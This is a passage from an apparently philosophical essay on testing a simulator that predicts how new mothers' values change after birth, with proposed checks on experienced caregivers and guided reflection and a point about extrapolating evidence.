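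Information and reflection are harder to vary, but some women have unusually large amounts of both. A woman who helped raise three younger siblings or worked for years as a midwife knows more than most about looking after babies before she has one. Paul would say she still lacks the knowledge that matters, and Piotrowski agrees that caring for other people's children doesn't give a full picture. A simulator should be able to predict whether such women's values change less than other women's after a birth, and in which direction. To test reflection, researchers could randomly invite some mothers to a series of discussions about their priorities and then have them answer the questionnaire again. The simulator would predict what the discussions would change.

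Failing one of these checks is stronger evidence against a simulator than passing is in its favour. If it misjudges mothers who have slightly more sleep or support than average, there is little reason to believe its predictions for a mother who has all the sleep and support she needs. If it gets them right, that is evidence for its predictions about mothers who are somewhat better off again, but the evidence weakens as mothers' circumstances get further from those tested.
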